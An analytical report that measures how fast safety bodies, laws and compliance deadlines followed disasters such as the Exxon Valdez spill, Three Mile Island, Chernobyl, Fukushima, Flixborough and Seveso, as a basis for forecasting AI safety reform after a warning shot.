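# How fast safety institutions formed after industrial disasters, and what that predicts for AI

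## What is a warning shot, and how is the speed of reform measured?

Many of the bodies and rules that regulate dangerous industries, from nuclear inspectorates to the law on oil tanker construction, were created after a particular disaster. Some appeared within months and others took a decade or more, while many disasters led to no reform. People who try to forecast the politics of artificial intelligence are interested in this history because they want to know how soon new safety institutions would exist if an AI system caused a serious accident. AI has very little record of its own, so the natural starting point is how long older industries took.

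Measuring the speed of reform from the historical record requires deciding what counts as the accident, what counts as an institution, and which day to start counting from. Each decision can change the result by years.

### Warning shots, focusing events and policy windows

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" in different ways. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, uses it for a limited disaster, well short of a threat to humanity's survival, that would serve as a "Chernobyl moment" for the technology. *Warning shot*, an entry in the effective altruism community's EA Forum wiki, uses it for a much larger event, a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people worry more about later catastrophes.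 The entry uses the broader term "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, whatever its size.

The wiki's definition counts an event as a warning shot only if it makes the world safer. By that definition every warning shot works, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often warning shots lead to reform. From here on, a warning shot means an event that makes a larger future danger visible without being that larger catastrophe, whether or not anyone acts on it.

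*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, a fair example of a warning shot from outside AI. Criminals locked the billing systems of the company that pipes petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline, and drivers queued and panic-bought petrol. The attackers caused no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the week of disruption made it easy to imagine an attack that did.

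Political scientists have an older term, the focusing event. John Kingdon coined it in a 1984 book on how subjects reach a government's agenda, and Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it precisely enough to test. Under that definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or group of people, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract.

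The blowout at an oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969 fits every part of this definition: it was a sudden accident, it hit a named stretch of coast, and the television news showed the oiled beaches. DeLeo and colleagues think the COVID-19 pandemic does not, although journalists and academics used the label freely, because it built up over weeks, specialists had expected something like it, and it had no particular location.

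"Warning shot" refers to what an event reveals and "focusing event" to how people learn of it, so an event can be one without being the other. A fireworks factory explosion caught on camera can be a focusing event without revealing any larger danger, and an alarming test result on page 80 of a technical report may be a warning shot that almost nobody notices.

Attention alone does not produce a law. Kingdon's standard account of what else is needed describes three streams of activity that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years and often without attracting attention. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is a short period when the streams join, bringing together a recognised problem, a ready proposal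 and a favourable political mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis add in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that this usually requires a "policy entrepreneur", who shows that a favoured solution answers the current problem.

In 1980, for example, public outcry over buried chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, led Congress to pass the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up such sites. House members who had been trying for five years to pass an oil-spill law had attached their bill to the Superfund bill. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the waste provisions and dropped the oil ones, and Senate leaders promised to deal with oil in the next Congress. By then Republicans had won the Senate, so those leaders were no longer in charge, and the new administration opposed the bill. Congress did not pass an oil-spill law for another ten years.

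### What counts as a response

"Safety institution" covers several kinds of organisation, which differ in who can create them. An industry safety body is set up and paid for by firms to set standards for, and inspect, one another. American nuclear operators founded the best-known example after the Three Mile Island accident. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to set and enforce rules. Not every public safety agency has that power. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules that follow. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on the comparison with US aviation in proposing an incident-reporting system for AI.

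Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators make rules under them. Technical standards specify engineering details, such as the space required between a tanker's outer and inner hulls, and bind nobody until a rule or contract adopts them. Treaties bind states, which must then bind their own firms, so a treaty can exist for years before it affects anyone. *Silver Linings* (Matejova, 2023) traces the 1969 convention on civil liability for oil pollution to the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon off south-west England in March 1967. The convention came into force in 1975. The United States signed it, but the Senate had still not ratified it in 1989.

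The speeds differ partly because some reforms need more people to agree than others. A few dozen companies can found a club by signing papers, while a US statute needs both chambers of Congress to pass the same text and, normally, the president to sign it.

### Three clocks and one oil spill

This report measures the speed of reform in three ways. Time to first institution is the number of months from the disaster to the formal founding of the first new or rebuilt safety body. Time to law runs from the disaster to the adoption of the first binding statute, rule or treaty made in response. Time to force runs from the disaster to the date when firms had to comply with the main new requirement. A single "time to reform" would hide the differences between these measures, which were large after the Exxon Valdez spill.

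On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons (some 42 million litres) of crude oil. Congress had by then tried for fourteen years to pass a general law on who pays for oil spills. Jones (1989), who chaired the House committee responsible and had sponsored the legislation since 1975, described in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* the "perverse legislative hell" it had been through. The House passed a version in five Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but the two never agreed on a text because they disagreed over pre-emption, which is whether a federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds.

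Earlier spills had not changed this. The Argo Merchant grounded off Nantucket in December 1976 and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons, nearly as much as the Exxon Valdez. The House passed a bill nine months later. The Senate did not pass its own until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile the two.

According to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, Jones introduced his latest bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Alaskan spill. The Senate passed its version on 4 August 1989 and the House followed on 9 November, by 375 votes to 5. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported in June 1990 that little had happened since the two versions went to a conference committee, and that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. The final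 compromise let states impose stricter liability than the federal law did, which settled the old dispute in the states' favour. The Senate passed it 99–0 and the House 360–0, and President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

In Kingdon's terms, the proposal had been ready since the 1970s. Some of the political conditions were also in place once the Reagan administration dropped its opposition in May 1984, but the bill still failed in that Congress and the next two. The spill plausibly supplied what had been missing, though other factors contributed. Wallenberg (1991), in *Great Expectations*, points out that Bush had just campaigned on a promise to be the environmental president, and more spills occurred while Congress deliberated.

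The dates come from government documents. The text of the Act gives the approval date and the double-hull timetable, the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Statement on Signing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) confirms the day of signature, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) gives the date of the design standard. The interval from 24 March 1989 to 18 August 1990 is 16 months and 25 days.

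| Step | Date | Time since 24 March 1989 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush signs the Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 16 months 25 days | U.S. Congress |
| Coast Guard publishes interim design standard for double hulls | 12 August 1992 | 40 months 19 days | U.S. Coast Guard |
| First deadline, for the oldest single-hulled ships | 1 January 1995 | 69 months 8 days | U.S. Congress |
| General deadline for single hulls | 1 January 2010 | 249 months 8 days | U.S. Congress |
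| Last deadline, for ships with only a double bottom or double sides, and for other exceptions | 1 January 2015 | 309 months 8 days | U.S. Congress |

Time to law is therefore 17 months, to the nearest month. Time to force is harder to reduce to one figure. The best-known new requirement, double hulls, applied at once to newly ordered tankers. But the oil was being carried in existing ships, which the Act phased out on a schedule based on size, age and hull type. Among tankers of 30,000 gross tons or more, single-hulled ships aged 28 or older were barred after 1 January 1995, and the age limit then fell year by year to 23. A large single-hulled tanker built in 1987 could therefore keep calling at ordinary US ports until 2010. Ships unloading at a deepwater port, or transferring cargo in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore, had until 2015. The sensible figure for comparison with other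 disasters is the first deadline for existing operators, 69 months here, with the last deadline, 309 months here, listed beside it when the phase-in is long.

The delay was deliberate because converting old tankers was difficult and retiring them faster would have disrupted world shipping, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014). The timetable did not change after it was set. Some owners asked whether adding only a double bottom or double sides would keep a ship in service longer, and the Coast Guard answered in 1999 that it would not. The agency wrote that position into its regulations in *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000).

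Still, a forecaster who recorded only "reform in 17 months" would expect the new hulls to prevent spills much sooner than they did. Tanker spills in US waters declined after 1990, but the National Academies' *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that the double-hull section could not be the reason, because its timetable was slow and the Coast Guard had been late with the section's other provisions. In 2004, fourteen years after the Act, the single-hulled Athos I struck a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and spilled more than 263,000 gallons of oil.

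The time to first institution is also 17 months, if we generously count bodies that deal with spills. The Act established such bodies, including a National Response Unit and local Area Committees, which had no legal existence before Bush signed it. If we count only bodies that prevent accidents, the entry would be "none", because the Act created no new regulator. The Coast Guard, which already oversaw tankers, wrote the new rules.

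### When the clock starts

The start date for measuring reform is obvious when a tanker hits a reef, but for other disasters it can be the most disputable number in the calculation. At Love Canal, the waste was buried decades before the scandal, and there was no single day of accident. Slow crises such as pandemics have the same problem. An official inquiry's report is another possible start date, because lawmakers often wait for it before they act. Suppose a plant leaks on 1 January, the company admits it on 1 June, an inquiry reports two years after the leak, and a statute follows six months later. Reform took 30 months from the accident, 25 from the disclosure and 6 from the report, and a minister would naturally prefer to count from the report because that makes reform look fastest.

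This report measures the time to reform from the day of the accident, or from the day of public disclosure if that came later. It never counts from the date of an inquiry report, because the inquiry is part of the response and the time it takes should be included in the delay.

This rule doesn't count the time during which a firm knew of an accident and kept quiet. That could matter a good deal in AI, where the developer may be the only party able to see that something went wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers of the most advanced systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Even then, officials might know about an incident for months before the public did, and the rule would not count those months. When the gap between accident and disclosure is long, the date of the accident should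 be reported alongside the date of disclosure.

A disaster that led to no reform should be recorded as "none". The Oil Pollution Act, for example, passed about 164 months after the Argo Merchant spill, but Congress did not pass it because of that spill, so the spill's time to law is "none". Leaving out such cases would make reform look faster and more certain than it is, and they are common. Matejova counts at least 38 major tanker spills, large mine leaks and nuclear disasters in the OECD's mostly rich member countries since the start of the twentieth century. Only a handful drew a notable public response, by which she means petitions, boycotts and demonstrations rather than new laws.

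## How fast did nuclear safety institutions form after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima?

Three reactor accidents dominate the history of nuclear safety: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. A new institution, law or treaty followed each within about a year and a half, but the first to act differed. American electricity companies founded a body to inspect one another less than nine months after Three Mile Island, well before the government issued its main new rule. Governments agreed two treaties five months after Chernobyl, while the world's reactor operators took three years to form an association. Japan's parliament took fifteen months to replace the regulator after Fukushima.

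| Months from accident or disclosure | Three Mile Island (28 March 1979) | Chernobyl (26 April 1986, disclosed 28 April) | Fukushima (11 March 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first institution | 8–9: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, December 1979 | 1: West German reactor safety ministry, 6 June 1986. 37: World Association of Nuclear Operators, 15 May 1989 | 18: Nuclear Regulation Authority, 19 September 2012 |
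| Time to law | 17: emergency planning rule, August 1980 | 5: two conventions, 26 September 1986 | 15: statute creating the new regulator, 20 June 2012 |
| Time to force | 24: plans in effect by 1 April 1981 | None: the conventions bind states, not firms | 28: new reactor standards, 8 July 2013 |

These figures leave out the emergency instructions that regulators sent to plants in the first weeks.

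### Three Mile Island: the industry moves before the inquiry reports

The Three Mile Island accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to relieve it. The valve then stuck open, although a control room instrument indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators took another reading to mean that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

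About half the fuel at Three Mile Island melted, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Very little radioactivity escaped. The two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. The accident was therefore almost purely a warning, since it did little physical harm but made a much worse accident easy to imagine.

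President Jimmy Carter promised an inquiry on 5 April and set it up on 11 April under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The utilities' chief executives formed a joint committee just as fast, within two weeks of the accident, according to *Three Mile Island* by the NRC's historian (Walker 2004). That committee had the industry's shared research institute open a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which published a long technical account of the accident in July. The center studied accidents but did not inspect plants or set standards for them, so it does not count here as the first institution.

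The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does count. Its first chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, told the NRC in March 1980 that the idea dated from April and May 1979, when many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. He said they "had equated safety with compliance with regulation" (meeting transcript, NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

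The executives decided to create INPO about five months before the Kemeny Commission reported on 30 October 1979, although people often credit the commission with it, as Claims Journal did in a 2010 news report. The commission did recommend that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", but by then the executives had a detailed plan. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a speech given as the Kemeny report reached the news, the utility chief Selby described a staff of about 200, an advisory council of outsiders, and a search for a president that was due to end before the new year. The inquiry probably made it harder for any company to stay out of INPO.

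The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident. Three months later, it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from member companies, an $11 million budget for 1980, and temporary offices. Its president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine. Fifty-four of the 64 eligible companies had paid their share, and none had refused. But INPO had completed only one trial evaluation of a plant, and Wilkinson warned the commissioners that his first teams "won't be very qualified". It therefore took longer than nine months before anyone was checking reactors in a new way.

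In the autumn of 1979 the NRC stopped issuing permits and licences for new plants while it worked out what to change. Carter asked it on 7 December to finish within six months, and he replaced its chairman. Kemeny had wanted to replace the five-member commission with a single administrator. Carter's advisers thought this would politicise decisions, and they found no support for the idea among key members of Congress, so Carter kept the commission and proposed giving its chairman more power.

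New rules took longer. The commissioners began work on emergency planning in July 1979 and issued the rule in August 1980, 17 months after the accident. The NRC needed only its own vote, yet it took about as long as Congress later took to pass the Oil Pollution Act. Under the rule, new plants could not get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, and existing plants had until 1 April 1981 to put theirs into effect.

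Most of the other technical changes were in the NRC's "action plan". The plan was still unsettled when INPO's leaders met the commissioners in March 1980. Lee cited an estimate that it would take 13,000 person-years to carry out, and he asked the NRC to choose a few priorities first. In November 1980 the agency issued a consolidated list of requirements for areas such as operator training, control-room instruments and accident monitoring, with a separate deadline for each item. Those deadlines extended over years, so the 24 months in the table measures only how long the emergency planning requirements took to come into force, not everything the NRC required because of the accident.

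### How INPO gets companies to comply

INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. INPO relies instead on pressure that starts mild and becomes much more severe.

INPO's plant evaluations start from a standard well above the legal minimum. Wilkinson wanted "benchmarks of excellence" drawn from the best practice that inspectors could find at any plant, and he expected them to rise as the inspectors saw more. In 1980 he planned for teams of six to eight people to spend one or two weeks at each plant, looking at management, procedures, training, maintenance, radiation control and the condition of the equipment. He wanted each team to include an engineer on loan from another utility, partly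 because the engineer would go home having seen what others did well and badly. By 1991 INPO was evaluating each plant about once every 17 months.

The report goes to the company's top management and not to the public. Wilkinson initially told the commissioners that the results would be "part of the public record", but Lee later corrected him, saying that each utility would decide whether to publish. Confidentiality became the rule. INPO officials told GAO that if outsiders could read the findings, staff would be less candid and companies would become defensive and aim only to meet requirements. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the companies.

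Every year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of all the plants from best to worst in a closed session, so competitors see each other's results but the public does not. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, executives of poorly performing plants must attend, explain their problems to the others and say how they will fix them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and knew less about its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he added.

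If a company still does not improve, INPO can go to its board, seek a change of leadership and apply pressure that can lead to a shutdown, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former utility executive. The best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators there routinely slept on duty. It closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board until it replaced the chief executive and other senior officials. Walker quotes a scholar who calls this style "management by embarrassment", but at Peach Bottom there was also a government shutdown order, and it's hard to know how much INPO would have achieved without it.

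The final pressure was insurance. After the accident, the plant's owner had to buy electricity to replace what the damaged reactor no longer produced, and other utilities saw that the same expense could ruin them. They set up a jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Under the terms that INPO's directors described in March 1980, payments would start six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. The estimated premium was $1.7 million a year for each reactor, and every policyholder would owe an extra "retrospective" premium if another member had an accident. Each policyholder therefore had a direct financial interest in how well other companies ran their plants.

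The link between NEIL and INPO was weaker at the start than outsiders believed. Selby had said in his speech that taking part in INPO would probably be a condition of buying the insurance. But lawyers warned that tying the two might break antitrust law, so the initial cover did not require INPO membership. This surprised Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, who had thought the purpose of the inspections was to decide who could buy the insurance. INPO's side replied that INPO had come first and the insurance tie second, and that they would find a lawful way to connect them later.

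By 1991 NEIL was receiving INPO's evaluation reports, and according to Wallace a plant's rating affects its premium and its coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance as a tool for regulating AI, treats the close link between the two organisations as a central part of the system. The link came after INPO was founded, so it helps to explain why companies kept obeying INPO but not why they founded it. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, but after a review by senior executives it had more power than before.

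### Why each utility was hostage to the others

Competitors do not usually pay for an organisation that criticises them. The best-known explanation of why the utilities did is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), in which the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that Three Mile Island convinced the industry's leaders that a disaster at any plant would damage all of them. The public, the regulator and investors would not distinguish a well-run company from the one that had failed, so even a well-run company could protect itself only by making the worst operators better.

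By the end of 1979, the NRC had frozen licensing even for companies that had done nothing wrong, and new requirements were raising costs at every reactor. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some nearly finished. Walker also blames falling demand for electricity, high interest rates and bad construction for the cancellations.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, makes a narrower version of the argument, that INPO came about because the utilities belatedly realised that they were insuring each other. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the damages the industry would have to pay after an accident and ensured that funds up to the limit would be available. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC, that Congress wanted to guarantee compensation for the public and feared that unlimited claims would keep private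 firms out of nuclear power. An amendment in 1975 added shared liability, which Devanney calls a "suicide pact". If the claims after an accident exceed the insurance of the plant responsible, every operator of a large reactor has to contribute, up to a fixed sum for each reactor.

Shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act gave utilities one more reason to care about their neighbours' safety, but it probably wasn't the main reason they set up INPO to inspect one another's plants. At the time of Three Mile Island, the most a company could have to contribute after an accident was $5 million for each reactor, roughly what the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, would pay a single owner for two and a half weeks of replacement power. Claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to require these contributions, and the arrangement had been in place since 1977 without prompting inspections.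 In 1991 the insurers that provided the industry's liability cover did not receive INPO's reports. The loss of public support and the threat of stricter regulation cost the companies far more than $5 million each.

The threat of regulation could also explain why the industry formed INPO. Walker found that industry leaders wanted to improve management partly to limit the role the NRC might otherwise take on. Companies would have joined whether they feared the NRC or an accident at another company, and one case cannot show which fear mattered more.

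### What the NRC did that INPO could not

The NRC could compel plants to act. It issued and withheld licences, wrote binding rules, inspected plants for compliance, and imposed fines, though these were small. It cited the owner of Three Mile Island for 148 violations and fined it $155,000, which was a record at the time but would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. After the accident the NRC also expanded a programme it had started in 1977, so that at least two of its own inspectors now work full time at every plant, whereas INPO teams only visit.

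Emergency planning was the clearest case of a job that only government could do, because evacuations depend on local officials. The NRC's 1980 rule set a zone of about ten miles around each plant where people might need protection from direct radiation, and another of about fifty miles where food might become contaminated. Some members of Congress objected that a state could now block a reactor by refusing to plan for an accident. But in July 1979 the Senate had three times narrowly rejected giving the NRC power to write plans for states that refused. The commissioners accepted the risk and hoped that local officials would cooperate.

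The other difference is that the NRC publishes its safety warnings, while INPO circulates its own privately. GAO counted about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had decided against a public notice because INPO had already alerted the industry, so the public might not have known about problems that the utilities did. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections at the time, but in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special team inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

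Peter Bradford, another commissioner, had raised a related worry with INPO's leaders in 1980, that self-regulating industry groups sometimes protect their weakest members. INPO's ranking system worked against this, but he could not have known that at a time when INPO had inspected only one plant.

### The film, the polls and the valve that stuck first

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. In the film, a television reporter witnesses a near-meltdown at a Californian reactor, and the company tries to hide how serious it was. A physicist warns her that a real meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. Pro-nuclear groups were still sending journalists rebuttals of the film when the reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began to melt and its owner made reassuring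 statements that turned out to be wrong. News magazines compared the accident to the film.

Public opinion changed quickly after Three Mile Island. In the polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed in 1994, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants before the accident and about 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45 per cent were on each side. Support recovered a little over the following months and then fell again, partly during the news coverage of the Kemeny report. Among local residents, approval of how the government had handled the emergency fell further, from 69 per cent in April 1979 to 32 per cent the following March, according to Walker.

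Nobody can say how much of this was due to the film, because it opened too close to the accident for polls to separate their effects, and the national argument over nuclear power had been growing more bitter for a decade. The film plausibly made the accident easier to understand as a story about a dangerous machine and a dishonest company. Its audience had not brought about any new rules in the two weeks before the accident, but that was hardly enough time to tell whether it would have.

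The valve failure at Three Mile Island had also happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and an operator worked out what was wrong and stopped the leak by closing a second valve. That year Carlyle Michelson, an engineer and NRC consultant, drafted an analysis showing how the water-level reading could mislead operators during such a leak. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, and the NRC both received drafts, but neither warned other plants effectively. The Kemeny Commission concluded that a proper warning about Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

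Davis-Besse is therefore recorded as "none" on all three clocks. It was a near miss known to a few engineers and officials, so it was never a focusing event. The technical lesson was as good as the one from Three Mile Island and came with less damage, but no politician or chief executive had any reason to act on it. After 1979 the industry and the NRC both tried to avoid missing such warnings again. The NRC opened an office to study reports from operating plants. INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center agreed that each would read every incident report that plants sent to the NRC, and that neither could dismiss one without the other's agreement.

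### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce it. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity that had not come from their own plant. Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet authorities admitted there had been an accident. We therefore count from 28 April in this case, although counting from 26 April would hardly change the results.

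The silence showed that no treaty clearly obliged a country to tell its neighbours about a reactor accident. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warning and a special conference in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. Government experts met there from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two conventions, which the agency's member states adopted on 26 September. The notification convention requires a state to report immediately any accident whose radioactivity could significantly affect another country. It came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The assistance convention sets out how states ask for and offer help.

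The IAEA made the negotiations much quicker. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were already members, so nobody had to negotiate who would host the talks or who could attend. The OECD excluded the Soviet Union, and any country with a veto could have blocked action in the Security Council. The IAEA also employed both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. Most importantly, it had published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, which the experts could turn into obligations. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was ready in the policy stream, and Gorbachev's speech removed the main political obstacle.

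The treaties were also easy to accept, because they mainly asked governments to promise things like notifying their neighbours of an accident, and neither requires any reactor to be safer. A treaty about preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took until 17 June 1994, about 98 months after the disaster. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, not on international inspectors with powers. INPO still contributes to the American report, and wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

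Reactor operators moved more slowly than diplomats. They met in Paris in October 1987 to plan an international version of INPO, and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow on 15 May 1989. It adopted INPO's method of visits by experienced staff from other plants. The association was founded 37 months after Chernobyl, whereas INPO was founded eight or nine months after Three Mile Island. The longer delay is unsurprising, because American utilities already shared a regulator and trade associations, while the new association had to bring together Soviet ministries, Western companies and state-owned monopolies before the Cold War had fully ended.

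The first new institution after Chernobyl, which belongs to neither group, was West Germany's federal ministry for the environment, nature conservation and reactor safety. The government created it on 6 June 1986, less than six weeks after the Soviet admission and nine days before an important state election. Strictly applied, the measure used here puts the time to first institution at one month. But the ministry mostly took over powers that other ministries already held, which is why the government could create it so fast. The 37 months is the more useful number for forecasting new capacity to prevent accidents.

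### Fukushima: a new regulator, but no new treaty

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan's existing regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government. The independence of both bodies became a central question after the accident, and *Krisenmanagement in Kerntechnischen Notfällen* (2025), a German study of the emergency response, included it in its list of interview questions.

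The cabinet hoped to open a replacement in April 2012. Opposition parties objected that its bill left the new agency too close to ministers and insisted on an independent commission. The Diet passed a compromise on 20 June, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September 2012, 18 months after the accident. Part of the delay came from negotiating a stronger, more independent regulator than the cabinet had proposed. The authority's new standards took effect on 8 July 2013 and applied to existing reactors. Nearly all of these had already shut down, and their owners could not restart them without complying. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, the phase-in of new oil tanker rules let non-compliant ships keep sailing for years. Japanese utilities also set up their own safety institute, modelled on INPO, in November 2012.

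Much less happened internationally. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require better protection against large releases of radioactivity, at existing plants as well as new ones. Governments could not agree on an amendment, and in February 2015 they adopted a non-binding statement instead, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

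This complicates the usual lesson from Chernobyl, that a standing international body lets governments act fast. The IAEA existed during all three accidents. After Three Mile Island it began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them, but no treaty followed. It had more members and experience after Fukushima than in 1986, but again no treaty followed. Chernobyl was different because radioactivity had crossed many borders, the missing obligation was obvious, and the remedy cost little, whereas the Swiss amendment would have required owners to spend money on old reactors. The nuclear record gives little reason to think that an existing institution makes governments want an agreement, though it can save them years once they do.

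## How fast did chemical safety rules follow Seveso and Bhopal?

Chemical accidents led to new rules more slowly than reactor accidents did, and the earliest responses placed the fewest demands on firms. The accidents that shaped the field were an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974, a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976, and a gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, the worst industrial accident on record. Europe took almost six years to adopt a law after Seveso. In the United States, engineers and manufacturers started voluntary programmes within about a year of Bhopal. Congress passed a disclosure law less than two years after the leak, but took almost six to order federal agencies to write rules for preventing such leaks.

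| Months from the accident | Flixborough (1 June 1974) | Seveso (10 July 1976) | Bhopal, US response (3 December 1984) | Bhopal, Indian response (3 December 1984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first institution | None: Parliament was already creating the Health and Safety Executive | None, apart from a clean-up bureau | 13 or less: Center for Chemical Process Safety, 1985 | None for plant safety |
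| Time to law | About 100: notification rules, 1982 | 71: Seveso directive, 24 June 1982 | 22: right-to-know law, 17 October 1986 | 18: Environment (Protection) Act, 23 May 1986 |
| Time to force | 103: 1 January 1983 | 102: existing plants, 8 January 1985 | 43: first toxic release reports, 1 July 1988 | 36: Factories Act amendment, 1 December 1987 |

### Flixborough: a law already in Parliament

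On Saturday 1 June 1974 a cloud of flammable vapour escaped from a chemical works near Flixborough, Lincolnshire, and exploded. The blast killed 28 of the 72 people on site and seriously injured 36. It would probably have killed many more on a weekday, when the main offices were full. Managers had hastily modified the equipment, and no senior manager on site had expertise in mechanical engineering.

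Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law on 31 July, two months after the explosion. But a government committee had recommended the law in 1972, and the bill was already before Parliament when the plant blew up. The two months therefore don't measure how quickly the explosion led to a law, for the same reason that the Oil Pollution Act isn't attributed to the Argo Merchant spill.

The Act made a specific response easier, because ministers could issue regulations under it to protect the public as well as workers. The authorities appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which reported in September 1976. It recommended that firms handling dangerous substances notify the authorities and survey their own hazards, according to IEEP's *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012), a chapter in a manual of European environmental policy. Officials had draft rules by 1979, but ministers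 did not issue any until 1982, partly because they were waiting for a European agreement. In December 1981 the minister Tom King told the Commons that a deal in Brussels would let the Health and Safety Executive make progress with its proposed regulations (Hansard, 1981).

### Seveso: three years of drafting and three of negotiation

The deal King meant was the Seveso directive. On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at the ICMESA factory in Meda, next to Seveso and north of Milan, and a toxic cloud escaped through a safety valve. According to the chronology in *A moral paradox*, a United Nations University study of the accident, the managers told local officials on 11 July that a herbicide had escaped. By 14 July the technical director of the parent company, Givaudan, knew that samples contained dioxin, a poison that people then associated with Vietnam. The company did not say so publicly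 until 20 July, and the first evacuation was on 26 July. Counting from 20 July instead of 10 July would not change the number of months in the table.

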